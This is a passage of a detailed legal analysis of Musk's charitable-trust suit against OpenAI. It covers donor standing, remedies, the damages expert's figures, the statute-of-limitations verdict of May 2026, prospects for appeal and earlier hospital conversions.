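The judge's best argument is that California courts often consult the Third Restatement and must follow the common law of trusts as it develops, under the state's Probate Code. She cited a 2022 appeal about Narcotics Anonymous, in which the court described the Third Restatement as an update of the rule in *Holt*. OpenAI had pointed out that this appeal concerned possible beneficiaries of a revocable trust and did not consider settlors. It also quoted the Third Restatement's commentary, which calls the settlor rule "a departure" from traditional doctrine. That wording makes it hard to treat the change as a clarification, as the judge did.

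Some California decisions also contradicted Gonzalez Rogers's view. In *Patton v. Sherwood* (2007), a state appeals court wrote that a settlor who keeps no reversionary interest cannot sue to enforce a charitable trust. Two federal trial judges in the state read the law the same way, in 2016 and 2025, and refused to treat *L.B. Research* as allowing donors in general to sue. OpenAI cited all three decisions. Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss them, but answered that OpenAI had no case showing that California must adopt the Third Restatement one provision at a time.

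Her reading of section 5142 is more doubtful. She found that Musk met its requirements through his special interest and an "arguable quasi-contractual interest". The statute requires a contractual interest, and Musk had given up his contract claim three months earlier. He had also told the court that he had no reversionary interest. OpenAI also argued that the section covers only corporations governed by California's nonprofit law, that its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and that no court had ever applied the section to a corporation from another state. The judge replied that OpenAI had built up its assets, worked and allegedly broke its duties in California. That is a reasonable argument for applying California law, but it doesn't address the statute's definition of "corporation", which seems to exclude OpenAI. If the common-law ground is sound, Musk may not need the statute.

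### Gifts through other organisations

OpenAI's other argument was that Musk had not given it the money. All $38 million had come through YC.org, OpenAI's early sponsor, or through his donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. OpenAI had told him to use YC.org, and YC.org had assured him beforehand that it could pass the money on. Nobody found a case in which one of these intermediaries had failed to pass money on.

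A donor to a donor-advised fund gets an immediate tax deduction because the gift is final and the fund may ignore the donor's advice about where to send the money. Musk's agreements with Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org reflected this and described his contributions as "unconditional and irrevocable". OpenAI argued that he therefore had no legal interest left by the time it received the money, and that if anybody was the settlor, it was Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org.

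The argument concerned federal as well as California law. Article III of the US Constitution, which limits what federal courts may hear, requires a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete injury of his own. OpenAI relied on the case of Philip Pinkert, who had sued Schwab Charitable Fund for taking excessive fees from his donor-advised fund. As The Tax Adviser explained, the trial judge dismissed the suit because Pinkert had given up legal control of the assets and so was not injured by the fees. The Ninth Circuit, which will hear any appeal from Gonzalez Rogers, upheld the dismissal in *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (Smith and Bress, 2022).

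The appeal court ruled on narrower grounds than OpenAI suggested. It held only that Pinkert had never had a right to advise on the money that paid the fees, so the fees had taken nothing from him. It did not decide whether a donor's right to advise the fund is a kind of property.

Gonzalez Rogers distinguished *Pinkert* on three grounds. Pinkert sued his own fund over a side issue, whereas Musk sued the charity that ultimately received the money, alleging that it had broken the terms of the gift. Musk also relied on his right to advise the funds to donate to OpenAI, which he had kept and used. Finally, the trial judge in *Pinkert* had distinguished the case of a donor who makes a restricted gift and sues to enforce the restriction, which was how Musk described his position. Gonzalez Rogers worried that OpenAI's proposed rule would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of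 charitable trusts".

That worry is serious because donor-advised funds have little reason to police a gift after making it, so under OpenAI's rule the attorney general would often be the only one left to do so. It would also be odd if OpenAI could defeat Musk's claim because he gave through a route that OpenAI had asked him to use, at least for the YC.org money.

The three grounds are less secure as a matter of legal logic. OpenAI argued that Musk's distance from the final recipient weakened his case, and that no court had ever let a donor to such a fund sue a charity the fund supported. A right to advise Vanguard on where to send money does not obviously include a right to control what the recipient does with it. The third ground also assumes that somebody restricted the gift. OpenAI argued that Musk could not bind the funds, and that there was no evidence the funds had imposed any conditions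 themselves. Musk's best reply is that his agreements with the funds do not address his understanding with OpenAI, and that OpenAI knew whose money it was receiving.

OpenAI called Musk's suit part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Courts limit standing partly to protect charities from harassment, but the judge did not mention that Musk owned a competitor when discussing standing.

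### Connecticut, New York and Delaware

Musk would probably have lost this argument in Connecticut. In *Herzog v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), a foundation had given the university money for scholarships in medical-related education. It alleged that the university had closed its nursing school and mixed the money with its general funds. The state's Supreme Court held that the foundation could not sue even if this was true, because it had not reserved the right to do so when it made the gift and the state's statute on charitable funds did not give donors that right. CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a law textbook chapter, presents it as the general American position that donors cannot enforce a charitable trust unless its terms say they can.

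New York made an exception in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001). R. Brinkley Smithers had promised a hospital $10 million for an alcoholism treatment centre. After he died, the hospital planned to sell the centre's building and was found to have moved money from the centre's endowment into its own general funds. The attorney general settled with the hospital, but Smithers's widow sued on behalf of his estate to enforce the original terms. An appeals court let her suit proceed, reasoning that a donor is better placed than the attorney general to watch over a gift. Musk's case is much harder than hers, because Smithers had set out his terms in correspondence with the hospital and his widow was not promoting a rival hospital.

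Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, seems less open to these suits than California. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court described the founder of a charitable corporation as making an outright gift, subject only to the limits in the corporation's certificate and bylaws. On that view, a founder who wants more control must write it into those documents or a separate agreement. But the court was describing gifts for the corporation's general purposes, so its statement doesn't settle what happens when a donor attaches a narrower condition.

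Legal scholars had criticised the expansion of donor standing well before Musk sued, and OpenAI used their work against him. Iris Goodwin wrote in 2005 that nearly all modern American authorities refuse to let donors enforce a restricted gift to a public charity unless the donors expressly kept the right to take it back. Evelyn Brody noted in a 2007 article on the "conundrum" of donor standing that even the Third Restatement does not give standing to donors whose gifts are for a charity's general purposes.

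Gonzalez Rogers was right that there is a trend. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law from 2000 that most states have adopted in some form, also lets settlors enforce charitable trusts. But Goodwin was writing about gifts to public charities, and OpenAI was a public charity. The law on those gifts has changed more slowly. The California Supreme Court has never decided whether to accept the newer position, and it may not get the chance in this case, because the jury decided only that Musk sued too late.

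### Who could sue an AI charity?

Suppose that a nonprofit AI laboratory in California, founded to publish its research, moves its staff and models into a private company and stops publishing, and that five people want to sue.

Section 5142 lists officers and directors but not employees, even though an employee may know exactly what happened. Traynor's reasons for letting trustees sue apply only in part to employees, who have the information but no duty to manage the charity. An employee's best course is to take the evidence to the attorney general, or to ask for relator status and pay for the case. Former OpenAI employees took the cheaper option in 2025 by signing a public letter urging the attorneys general to act.

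A user of the laboratory's products is even less likely to be allowed to sue. In a Missouri case summarised by Ott Law, plaintiffs alleged that a trust meant to help the children of two counties with higher education had never done so, and the state's Supreme Court held that they could not sue. A mission to benefit all of humanity is much broader, and no user can claim a special interest in it that everybody else lacks. Suing without standing can also be expensive. Nonprofit Issues' *Court Says Suit Against Donors Violates Anti-SLAPP Law* describes how a community group and two taxpayers tried to stop UCLA from using a $40 million gift for a conference centre. A California court threw the suit out under a law against suits that penalise people for taking part in public affairs. Under that law, the losing plaintiff normally pays the defendant's legal fees.

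Losing business does not by itself entitle a rival company to sue a charity for departing from its purpose. In *Musk v. Altman*, xAI was a plaintiff, but its claims belonged to a separate phase of the case. Meta, which had given OpenAI nothing, could only write to the attorney general. Musk was able to sue because he had donated to OpenAI, and competing with it did not affect his standing.

A donor who gave $50 with no conditions made a general gift, which does not create a trust even under the Third Restatement. If the donor wrote "for open-source research" on the payment and the laboratory accepted it, the law is less clear. Gonzalez Rogers set no minimum amount, so on her reasoning this donor might qualify as a settlor. Few people would sue over $50, but the ruling would not stop a wealthy competitor from paying a small donor's lawyers. A California statute also requires charities to use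 money they raise from the public for the purposes they advertised. Musk relied on that statute too, but OpenAI cited several decisions holding that only the attorney general or a relator can enforce it.

A former director comes closest to having standing, but it depends on when she files. Debra Turner was a director of a San Diego charity when she sued her four colleagues over a $15 million settlement with the founder's disinherited son. They did not re-elect her, and then argued that she had lost the right to continue the suit. Guerrero rejected this argument because it would let directors end any such case by removing the person who brought it. But the plaintiff must hold her seat on the day she files. Musk had left OpenAI's board six years before he sued. The directors who removed Altman in November 2023 and then gave up their own seats had the same problem, although they could have tried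 to sue before they left. A newer Restatement, on charitable nonprofit organisations, would also allow a suit by a director who lost her seat because she had tried to address the harm. California's statute has no such provision.

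## What could a court order if it found a breach?

Even a plaintiff with standing can obtain only a remedy that the court has the power to order. California gives judges broad discretion over remedies in charity cases. Section 5142, which lists who may sue, allows a plaintiff to ask a judge to stop or correct the breach, to award damages for it, or to "otherwise remedy" it.

A court can issue an injunction ordering a charity's managers to do something or to stop, and this works best before any money has moved. If it is too late for an injunction, a judge can make them return assets to the charity or pay their value. A judge can also order disgorgement, which takes away the gains someone made from the breach, regardless of how much the claimant lost. Other options are to remove directors, appoint a receiver to run the organisation for a time, or undo a transaction and return everyone to their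 position before it.

In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk (2026) called such orders "ordinary and appropriate" when trustees betray a charity. He cited a 2018 case in which a California court removed directors and appointed a receiver after a jury verdict against the Wounded Warriors Support Group, and a 2013 settlement that removed directors of Help Hospitalized Veterans. The attorney general brought both cases, as OpenAI (2026) pointed out in its response, so neither shows what a donor can obtain.

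### Why the judge decides

A judge decides whether to grant an injunction, remove trustees or unwind a transaction. These remedies come from England's Court of Chancery, which enforced trusts and gave orders in the name of fairness, or "equity", without a jury. Separate common-law courts awarded money and used juries. American courts have since merged the two systems, but the Constitution preserves the right to a jury in federal court only for the kinds of claim that the common-law courts heard.

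Juries decide damages for a loss, but an order to give up gains can be either a legal remedy or an equitable one. Musk argued that his claim was legal because he wanted a sum of money, not any particular property. According to Daily Journal's *Musk can't seek punitive damages in OpenAI fraud case, judge rules* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers held on 31 March that the claim was equitable, which also ruled out punitive damages.

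After that ruling, a jury's verdict would be binding on few issues. On 16 April Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft accepted the judge's proposal for an advisory jury and a separate phase on remedies (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*). Eight days later the judge let Musk drop his fraud claims.

Because these remedies rest on fairness, a judge may refuse them to a plaintiff who has behaved badly. OpenAI raised this defence, called "unclean hands", alleging that Musk had tried to hire away its staff to build a rival. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors never reached that question.

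### From $38 million to $134 billion

If Musk had asked only for his donations back, he would have claimed $38 million. He could ask for far more through disgorgement, which is based on what the wrongdoer gained. His only damages expert was C. Paul Wazzan, an economist at the consultancy Berkeley Research Group who also invests in start-ups.

Wazzan multiplied the value of OpenAI's for-profit company by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the part of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk, between 50 and 75 per cent. Drew's *What OpenAI Could Owe Elon Musk; An xAI Hiring Spree* gives the company's value as $500 billion. At that value, a 26.2 per cent share is worth $131 billion, and half of that is $65.5 billion. This matches the bottom of the range in Musk's January 2026 notice to the court, which Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026) reported. The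 top of the range is three-quarters of about $146 billion, so Wazzan must have used a higher value for the stake at that end.

For Microsoft, he multiplied the company's gains by 26.2 per cent and then by Musk's 50 to 75 per cent. Working backwards from his results gives gains of roughly $102 billion to $128 billion.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the nonprofit's stake | $131 billion | About $146 billion |
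| Part credited to Musk | 50% | 75% |
| Claim against OpenAI | $65.50 billion | $109.43 billion |
| Claim against Microsoft | $13.30 billion | $25.06 billion |
| Total | $78.80 billion | $134.49 billion |

Most reports rounded these totals to $79 billion and $134 billion. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gave a higher figure that the January numbers do not support.

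The least certain number is the 50 to 75 per cent. Wazzan drew it from four things: Musk's share of the money given before he left in 2018, the shareholding the founders had pencilled in for him in 2017, his current stake in xAI, and his non-monetary help, such as recruiting. In OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026), the defence lawyers attacked each of them:

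- Wazzan treated early gifts as worth more than later ones, but cited no study and could not say when the change came.
- The 2017 shareholding belonged to a company that the founders never created, and it assumed that Musk would invest $100 million in it.
- Wazzan listed Musk's stakes in five companies but used only the largest, xAI.
- He credited Musk with recruiting the researcher Durk Kingma, but admitted under oath that he did not know who Kingma was.

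They also called the method a "black box" because nobody could see how the four factors combined into a percentage. When asked how much of the range came from money and how much from other help, Wazzan replied, "I haven't parsed it out." He also had not valued the work of Altman, Brockman or Sutskever. Microsoft objected that the amount sought from it counted the same gains twice.

These flaws are serious, but the claim would have been enormous even with a better percentage. Musk gave about 29 per cent of the $133 million that OpenAI had received in donations by 2021, and that share of the $131 billion stake is about $37 billion. The larger problem is assuming that a donor's share of the gifts becomes a share of everything the charity later owns. Investors receive that kind of return because they buy shares, and two of Wazzan's four factors, the 2017 plan and the xAI stake, measure what Musk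 might have owned as an investor. Disgorgement covers only the profit that the wrong produced, and Wazzan did not try to separate that profit from profit with other causes.

At a hearing on 13 March, Gonzalez Rogers also found the calculations "not particularly persuasive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*. But she would not exclude them on the basis of "a five-page motion". She said that without Wazzan "this trial is done", because Musk would have no evidence of damages, as PYMNTS's *Musk's $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge* reported.

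The judge explained her decision on 25 March in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She had to decide whether the method was too unreliable for a jury to hear, not whether she agreed with it. Cherry-picking affected how much weight the evidence deserved. An expert on damages could assume that the defendants had done wrong and leave others to prove it. She left double-counting until after the trial, but noted that Musk could not recover twice. The order let Wazzan testify without endorsing his figures, and as the judge of remedies she could still have rejected all of them.

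### The change of April 2026

Under the January notice, the OpenAI nonprofit would have paid Musk half to three-quarters of its own assets. Musk had accused others of stealing a charity, and he ran a competitor. OpenAI made use of this in April, when it told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the suit sought more than $100 billion from its nonprofit foundation, The American Bazaar (2026) reported.

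Musk had said in March that he would not profit from the case, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says He Won't Profit From OpenAI Lawsuit*. On 7 April, less than three weeks before jury selection, he made this formal and renounced any remedy for himself. He now asked the judge for five orders:

- OpenAI and its companies must keep to commitments on safety, open research and public benefit, under the court's continuing supervision.
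- Altman must leave the nonprofit's board, and he and Brockman must give up their posts in the company.
- Altman and Brockman must hand their shares and other personal gains to the charity.
- Everyone else who gained at the charity's expense, including Microsoft, must do the same.
- OpenAI must undo its conversion and operate as a nonprofit again.

The new request fits trust law better than the old one, because a settlor who enforces a charitable trust normally seeks to return property to its purpose and has no right to keep it. OpenAI replied that a claim for the nonprofit's benefit is "derivative" (brought on an organisation's behalf), and that Gonzalez Rogers had already dismissed Musk's derivative claims. But those claims concerned directors' duties to the corporation, and their dismissal doesn't mean that a settlor can't ask a court to restore a trust.

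OpenAI had a better argument against removing Altman. Section 5223 of the Corporations Code lets only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general ask a court to remove a director, and Musk was none of these.

The change also made Musk's damages figure largely meaningless. Wazzan had testified that all the OpenAI gains he measured, up to $109 billion, belonged to the nonprofit, and ordering the nonprofit to pay itself would achieve nothing. New money could come only from Microsoft, at most $25 billion on Wazzan's figures, or from insiders and other shareholders, whose gains he had not calculated. Those gains could be large, since Brockman's stake alone was worth about $30 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Yet Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, still described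 a claim for up to $134 billion to go to the charity. Near the end of the trial, Local News Matters noted that nobody had explained how this would work.

The change made sense as publicity. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI opposes Elon Musk's "amended" notice of remedies* (2026) observed that jurors would probably prefer it to making the world's richest man richer. OpenAI called it part of a planned press campaign because the Wall Street Journal quoted Musk's lawyer within minutes of the filing.

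Musk no longer stood to receive money, but the suit still looked much like a rival's. The orders he sought would have removed OpenAI's chief executive and president, and any product release or fundraising that touched on the founding commitments could have come before a judge. That could have helped xAI more than a payment would. But a sincere founder who thought the charity had fallen into the wrong hands would ask for the same orders, so they can't show his motive. Gonzalez Rogers had already decided that the jury could hear about xAI, because Musk's credibility and financial incentives were "directly at issue".

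### Could a court undo the restructuring?

Musk called unwinding the conversion the most fundamental of his requests. It would also have been the hardest order to carry out, partly because OpenAI had restructured more than once. Reversing the October 2025 deal would have brought back the capped-profit company, which already had outside investors. To restore the nonprofit laboratory, the court would also have had to undo the 2019 restructuring. Musk's expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, testified that he was concerned about the "earlier" restructurings, not the 2025 transaction.

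Musk's lawyers relied on antitrust cases, including *Steves & Sons v. JELD-WEN* (2021), in which an appeals court upheld an order unwinding a merger even though the private plaintiff had sued four years after the deal closed. The case shows that delay doesn't always prevent such an order. But a court that breaks up a merger can have the business sold to another company that will run it for profit, while no buyer could keep OpenAI's business a charity.

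The court would instead have to order the investors' shares cancelled or bought out. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion by the time of the verdict, and the nonprofit's main asset was its stake in the company. Employees also hold shares, which a charity can't offer, so many might leave, some perhaps for xAI. The laboratory would need a new source of money as well, since its founders had concluded by 2017 that donations would not be enough.

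Trust law generally protects people who pay a fair price for trust property without knowing of a breach. Microsoft might not qualify because, according to Bloomberg Government, Gonzalez Rogers had found "considerable evidence" for a jury to weigh on whether the company knew of wrongdoing. Later investors would have trouble claiming they didn't know about a lawsuit that had been in the news since February 2024, but many of them could fairly point out that two attorneys general had reviewed the restructuring and let it proceed.

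Musk had also weakened his own position. After the judge refused to block the first version of the plan in March 2025, Musk did not try to stop the second, which OpenAI disclosed in September, a month before the deal closed. At the March 2026 hearing, his trial lawyer, Steven Molo, told the judge that the attorneys general's role had "nothing to do with the issues in the case". She then barred OpenAI's witnesses from telling the jury what the attorneys general had decided. Three weeks after the hearing, Musk asked her to reverse the deal that the attorneys general had reviewed.

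A judge who found a breach would have had less drastic choices. She could have ordered the company to issue more shares to the Foundation, much as states obtained money for the public in earlier conversions, or tightened the Foundation's control over safety and publication. Even that tighter control would have been difficult to supervise. "Open research" and "safety-first" are too vague to determine which models a company may release, and an injunction needs clearer terms because a court can punish a breach of it as contempt.

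Gonzalez Rogers had scheduled the remedies phase to begin on 18 May, while the jury was deliberating, according to Daily Journal's *Remedies phase in OpenAI charitable trust trial begins Monday* (2026). The verdict came the same day, so she never had to choose a remedy.

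## Why did Musk lose without a ruling on the mission?

Musk lost because he missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for filing a claim. Such deadlines are not specific to charities, and a plaintiff who misses one loses however strong the claim is. Legislatures set them because witnesses forget, documents disappear, and people eventually need to know that nobody will challenge what they have built.

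### When the clock starts

The time limit for suing normally starts when the claim "accrues", meaning when the last thing needed for a valid claim has happened. For a breach of trust, that is usually the breach. California's discovery rule delays the start until the plaintiff discovers the claim or has reason to discover it.

Having reason to discover a claim requires much less than knowing about it. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who suspects wrongdoing must decide whether to sue and can't wait until she has all the facts. To save his case, Musk therefore had to show both that he learned the worst of it late and that what he knew earlier had not obliged him to look further.

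Musk filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024 and added Microsoft as a defendant that November. The American Bazaar reported the resulting cut-off dates.

| Claim | Defendants | Time limit | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

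The time limit for fraud is three years. Unjust enrichment had a shorter limit because Musk's lawyers had conceded that the claim rested on quasi-contract. Musk also lost about five months by withdrawing his first suit, since the cutoff dates are counted back from the federal complaint. That probably made no difference, because most of the evidence against him predates 2021.

### What Musk knew

The earliest evidence came from Musk's deposition, in which he testified that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled" and thought the real aim might be a closed company run for maximum profit. He stopped his quarterly gifts that year. But OpenAI had not yet set up a for-profit company, and Altman and Brockman then assured him they would keep the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers held in January 2026 that his suspicion did not settle the matter.

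The later documents are harder to explain away. According to FindLaw's text of the January ruling, on 31 August 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet (a summary of the terms for investors) for the company that became OpenAI LP. On 6 March 2019 he sent Musk a draft of the public announcement, which described a "capped-profit" company. Musk did not reply to either.

Five days later, after press reports about the new company, Musk did write to Altman, asking him to make clear that Musk had "no financial interest" in OpenAI's for-profit arm. This is probably the most damaging message in the case on timing, because it shows that Musk knew the for-profit arm existed and cared enough to want his distance from it known. He had also refused to fund a for-profit affiliate in September 2017, so he could hardly claim to have missed its significance.

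Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI in July 2019. In September 2020, after reports that OpenAI had exclusively licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, Musk said this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He made his last rent payment the same month. His first lawsuit, in 2024, made much the same complaint about GPT-4. He had stated the core of his case in public at least ten months before the earliest cut-off date.

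Musk also had a source close to OpenAI. In 2018 Shivon Zilis, now his co-plaintiff, asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing", according to The Ringer (2026). Musk did not necessarily know everything Zilis knew, but the message makes it harder to believe that he had no way to find out more.

### A change by degrees

Musk responded that OpenAI changed gradually and hid how far it had gone. When Altman told Musk about OpenAI LP in March 2019, Altman wrote that all the investors were clear "that they should never expect a profit", but the cap on their profits was above $250 billion. Musk's lawyers called the cap "illusory" and OpenAI's public statements "bare bones". Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap, or told him that the nonprofit had moved substantially all of its assets into the company.

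This is a serious argument, since many charities own businesses and a donor who hears of one has no reason to assume wrongdoing. At trial Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). On that analogy, Musk knew about the shop in 2019 but did not learn that it was selling the paintings until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023.

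The discovery rule makes Musk's argument harder. He had co-founded OpenAI, believed that its managers had once tried to trick him, and left two messages about the new for-profit company unanswered. He could have asked what OpenAI was transferring to it. Altman's statement about profits might have reassured a stranger, but Musk's remarks in 2020 suggest that it had not reassured him.

Musk also argued that the breach was not complete until the 2023 deal, which he said removed the limit on investors' profits. The deal still had a cap, but it would rise by 20 per cent a year, doubling about every four years, so it would restrain profits very little in the long run.

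California law gives some support to plaintiffs who sue over the latest in a series of wrongs. In *Aryeh v. Canon* (2013), which Gonzalez Rogers cited on the question of when claims accrue, the state's Supreme Court let a copy shop owner sue over recent overcharges on a leased copier, even though he had noticed the first ones too long ago to sue over them. That rule applies to duties that recur, such as charging the right amount each month. It is uncertain whether a charity's duty to keep its work inside the charity recurs in the same way. OpenAI also argued, according to Law360, that it had spent all of Musk's donations years before the deadline. If so, none of his money was left to misuse in 2023.

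Musk's best evidence that OpenAI had taken the work out of the charity was the transfer of staff and intellectual property after March 2019, but relying on it made his suit look late. His own nonprofit expert's concern about the earlier restructurings had the same effect. If his lawyers put the breach in 2023 instead, they had to explain why a larger investment in an existing for-profit company broke his terms when the first investment had not. He could reconcile the two arguments only by claiming concealment, so much of the case depended on whether jurors believed him about what he had understood and when.

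OpenAI twice asked Gonzalez Rogers to throw out the claims because they were filed too late, and she refused both times. Whoever decides the facts normally determines what a person knew or should have known, and she quoted an earlier case saying that a defendant who wants to resolve that question before trial has "an extremely difficult burden".

### Three weeks in Oakland

Musk dropped his fraud claims three days before the trial began, which narrowed the case to the three claims in the table. The Ringer reports that he approached OpenAI's founders about a settlement two days before the trial. When Brockman rebuffed him, Musk replied that by the end of the week "you and Sam will be the most hated men in America".

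Proceedings opened on 27 April. The jury of six women and three men heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Musk testified first, over parts of three days. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever testified about the founding and the split, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also testified. Much of the evidence concerned the merits. The jurors saw a 2015 message in which Musk told Altman that governance was "critical" because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction, and Molo pressed Brockman on his private notes. Molo also spent hours on the board's removal of Altman in 2023, to cast doubt on Altman's honesty.

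Musk said he realised in three phases that OpenAI was becoming a business, with the last phase beginning around 2022. According to Law360, he said he recognised the breach only late that year, in connection with Microsoft's $10 billion deal. With either date, both claims against OpenAI would have been filed in time. The Ringer's reporter, who attended the first and last weeks of the trial, thought the explanation "lazily executed" and saw little sign that it held the jurors' attention.

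In closing arguments on 14 May, Molo told the jurors not to let OpenAI "trick" them into believing that the evidence supported the deadline defence. Savitt, for OpenAI, replied that deadlines protect defendants from "opportunistic lawsuits" brought after memories have faded. He said his team had tried to count how often witnesses claimed not to remember something, and had reached between 150 and 200, nearly all on Musk's side. Although the count came from OpenAI's own lawyer, it was an effective way to show jurors the purpose of the deadline. It also raised doubts about Musk's memory, on which his account of the three phases rested.

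Both sides had agreed on a verdict form that put the filing deadline first. If the jurors found a claim late, they did not need to consider whether anyone had created a charitable trust or breached one. They began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 18 May and finished at 10:23, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, had been testifying in the remedies phase for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to say there was a verdict.

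The jury unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims against OpenAI too late. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the breach of trust claim.

The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said (Michigan Public, 2026), adding that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it. She dismissed the claims from the bench and promised a brief written ruling.

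### What the verdict decided

The jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They gave no reasons, so nobody can tell whether they thought the limitations period began with the term sheet, the 2019 announcement or the Microsoft licence. They did not decide whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

Both sides claimed more than the jury had decided. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when, as The Decoder reported. The jury found only that his claims came too late, which does not imply that they were good. Savitt told reporters that the decision was "substantive" because it meant Musk had been saving his claims to use as a weapon against a competitor. His theory about Musk's reasons is plausible, but the jurors did not have to accept it to reach their verdict.

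Musk's broader complaint, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), was that the judge had given people a licence to loot charities as long as they kept it quiet for a few years. This is wrong as a description of the law, because under the discovery rule the limitation period does not start if a charity's managers hide their conduct well enough. Musk lost because the jurors thought he knew, or should have known. The decision also sets no precedent, since a trial court's finding about one man's knowledge binds nobody else, though a published appeal decision against him might.

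The criticism is stronger when applied to conversions that are slow and partly public. A donor who had sued OpenAI in 2019 would have been told that the nonprofit was still in control, that profits were capped and that nothing irreversible had happened, and a court might well have agreed. A donor who waits until the change is beyond doubt may be told that it is too late to sue because the first step was years ago. Charity managers could exploit this without hiding anything, by taking small steps and announcing each one blandly.

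That problem is real, but Musk's case is a poor example of it. He had money for lawyers and direct access to Altman, and by September 2020 he had said publicly that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. He could have sued then, or asked OpenAI to sign an agreement pausing the deadline to sue while they talked. An ordinary donor who knew only what appeared in the press would deserve more sympathy, and a jury might well treat them differently.

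Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so a claim about OpenAI's 2019 restructuring would not have expired under that rule before 2029. A slow conversion can therefore still face review after the donors' right to sue has expired. That review depends on a public official's willingness to act, and courts first let other people sue charities because of this weakness.

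### The appeal

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The Decoder's headline describes the appeal as already under way, but the article reports only his announcement.

Musk faced an obstacle to appealing, because a losing party in federal court can usually appeal only when the whole case is over, and the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still undecided. A judge can allow an earlier appeal by making her ruling on some of the claims final if she sees no good reason to wait. Molo told reporters that he expected to ask Gonzalez Rogers to do this. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported on 26 May that Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal and getting ready for a possible second phase of the case.

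The legal press seems to have reported neither a final judgment on the tried claims nor a notice of appeal from Musk between June and early December 2026. The lack of a judgment would explain the lack of a notice, since the usual thirty days for filing one run from the judgment. Judgment on the tried claims may be waiting for the rest of the case, which was still active in August, when Musk answered the counterclaims. A filing could have gone unreported, but on this evidence Musk has announced an appeal that no court is considering.

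The appeal that xAI filed in July 2026 comes from a separate trade-secret case, which does not concern OpenAI's mission. Another judge, Rita Lin, dismissed that case, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

If Musk appeals, his chances look poor. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and when he learned of his claim is a question of fact. Goldman noted that Gonzalez Rogers hinted at this after the verdict. Musk can't easily object that the jurors considered the deadline first, because his lawyers agreed to the verdict form. His best hope would be to show a legal error, perhaps over whether the 2023 deal was a new breach with its own filing deadline.

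Even if Musk won his appeal on the deadline, he might not get a ruling on the mission. Federal appeals judges must decide for themselves whether a plaintiff has standing under the Constitution, whatever the trial judge decided. The Ninth Circuit could dismiss the case for lack of standing, without considering the deadline, because Musk gave through intermediaries. If it found standing and ruled for him on the deadline, it would probably send the case back to Oakland for more proceedings. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*, said of the substantive issues that it was "not quite clear whether we ever will get to see them".

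## What happened when earlier charities became businesses?

No court has decided whether OpenAI abandoned its mission, but courts and regulators have often ruled on other charities' attempts to become businesses. Most of these charities were American hospitals and health insurers, and the main wave of conversions came in the 1990s and early 2000s.

### Why a better purpose is not enough

Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles was a nonprofit corporation founded in 1927, with close ties to an order of Franciscan sisters. In 1971 its directors leased the hospital to a company of hospital entrepreneurs for 25 years. The company would pay at least $800,000 a year for the first two years and $1 million a year after that, and the directors planned to spend much of the money on free clinics for the poor. California's attorney general objected that the corporation was supposed to use its assets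 to run a hospital.

The trial court approved the lease, but the California Court of Appeal reversed in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977). The judges looked at the corporation's name and articles, its 44 years of running a hospital, and what it had told tax officials and donors. They concluded that the corporation could open clinics as well as run the hospital, but could not give up the hospital for them. If it did, its assets would pass to the successors named in its articles, beginning with a hospital in Santa Barbara.

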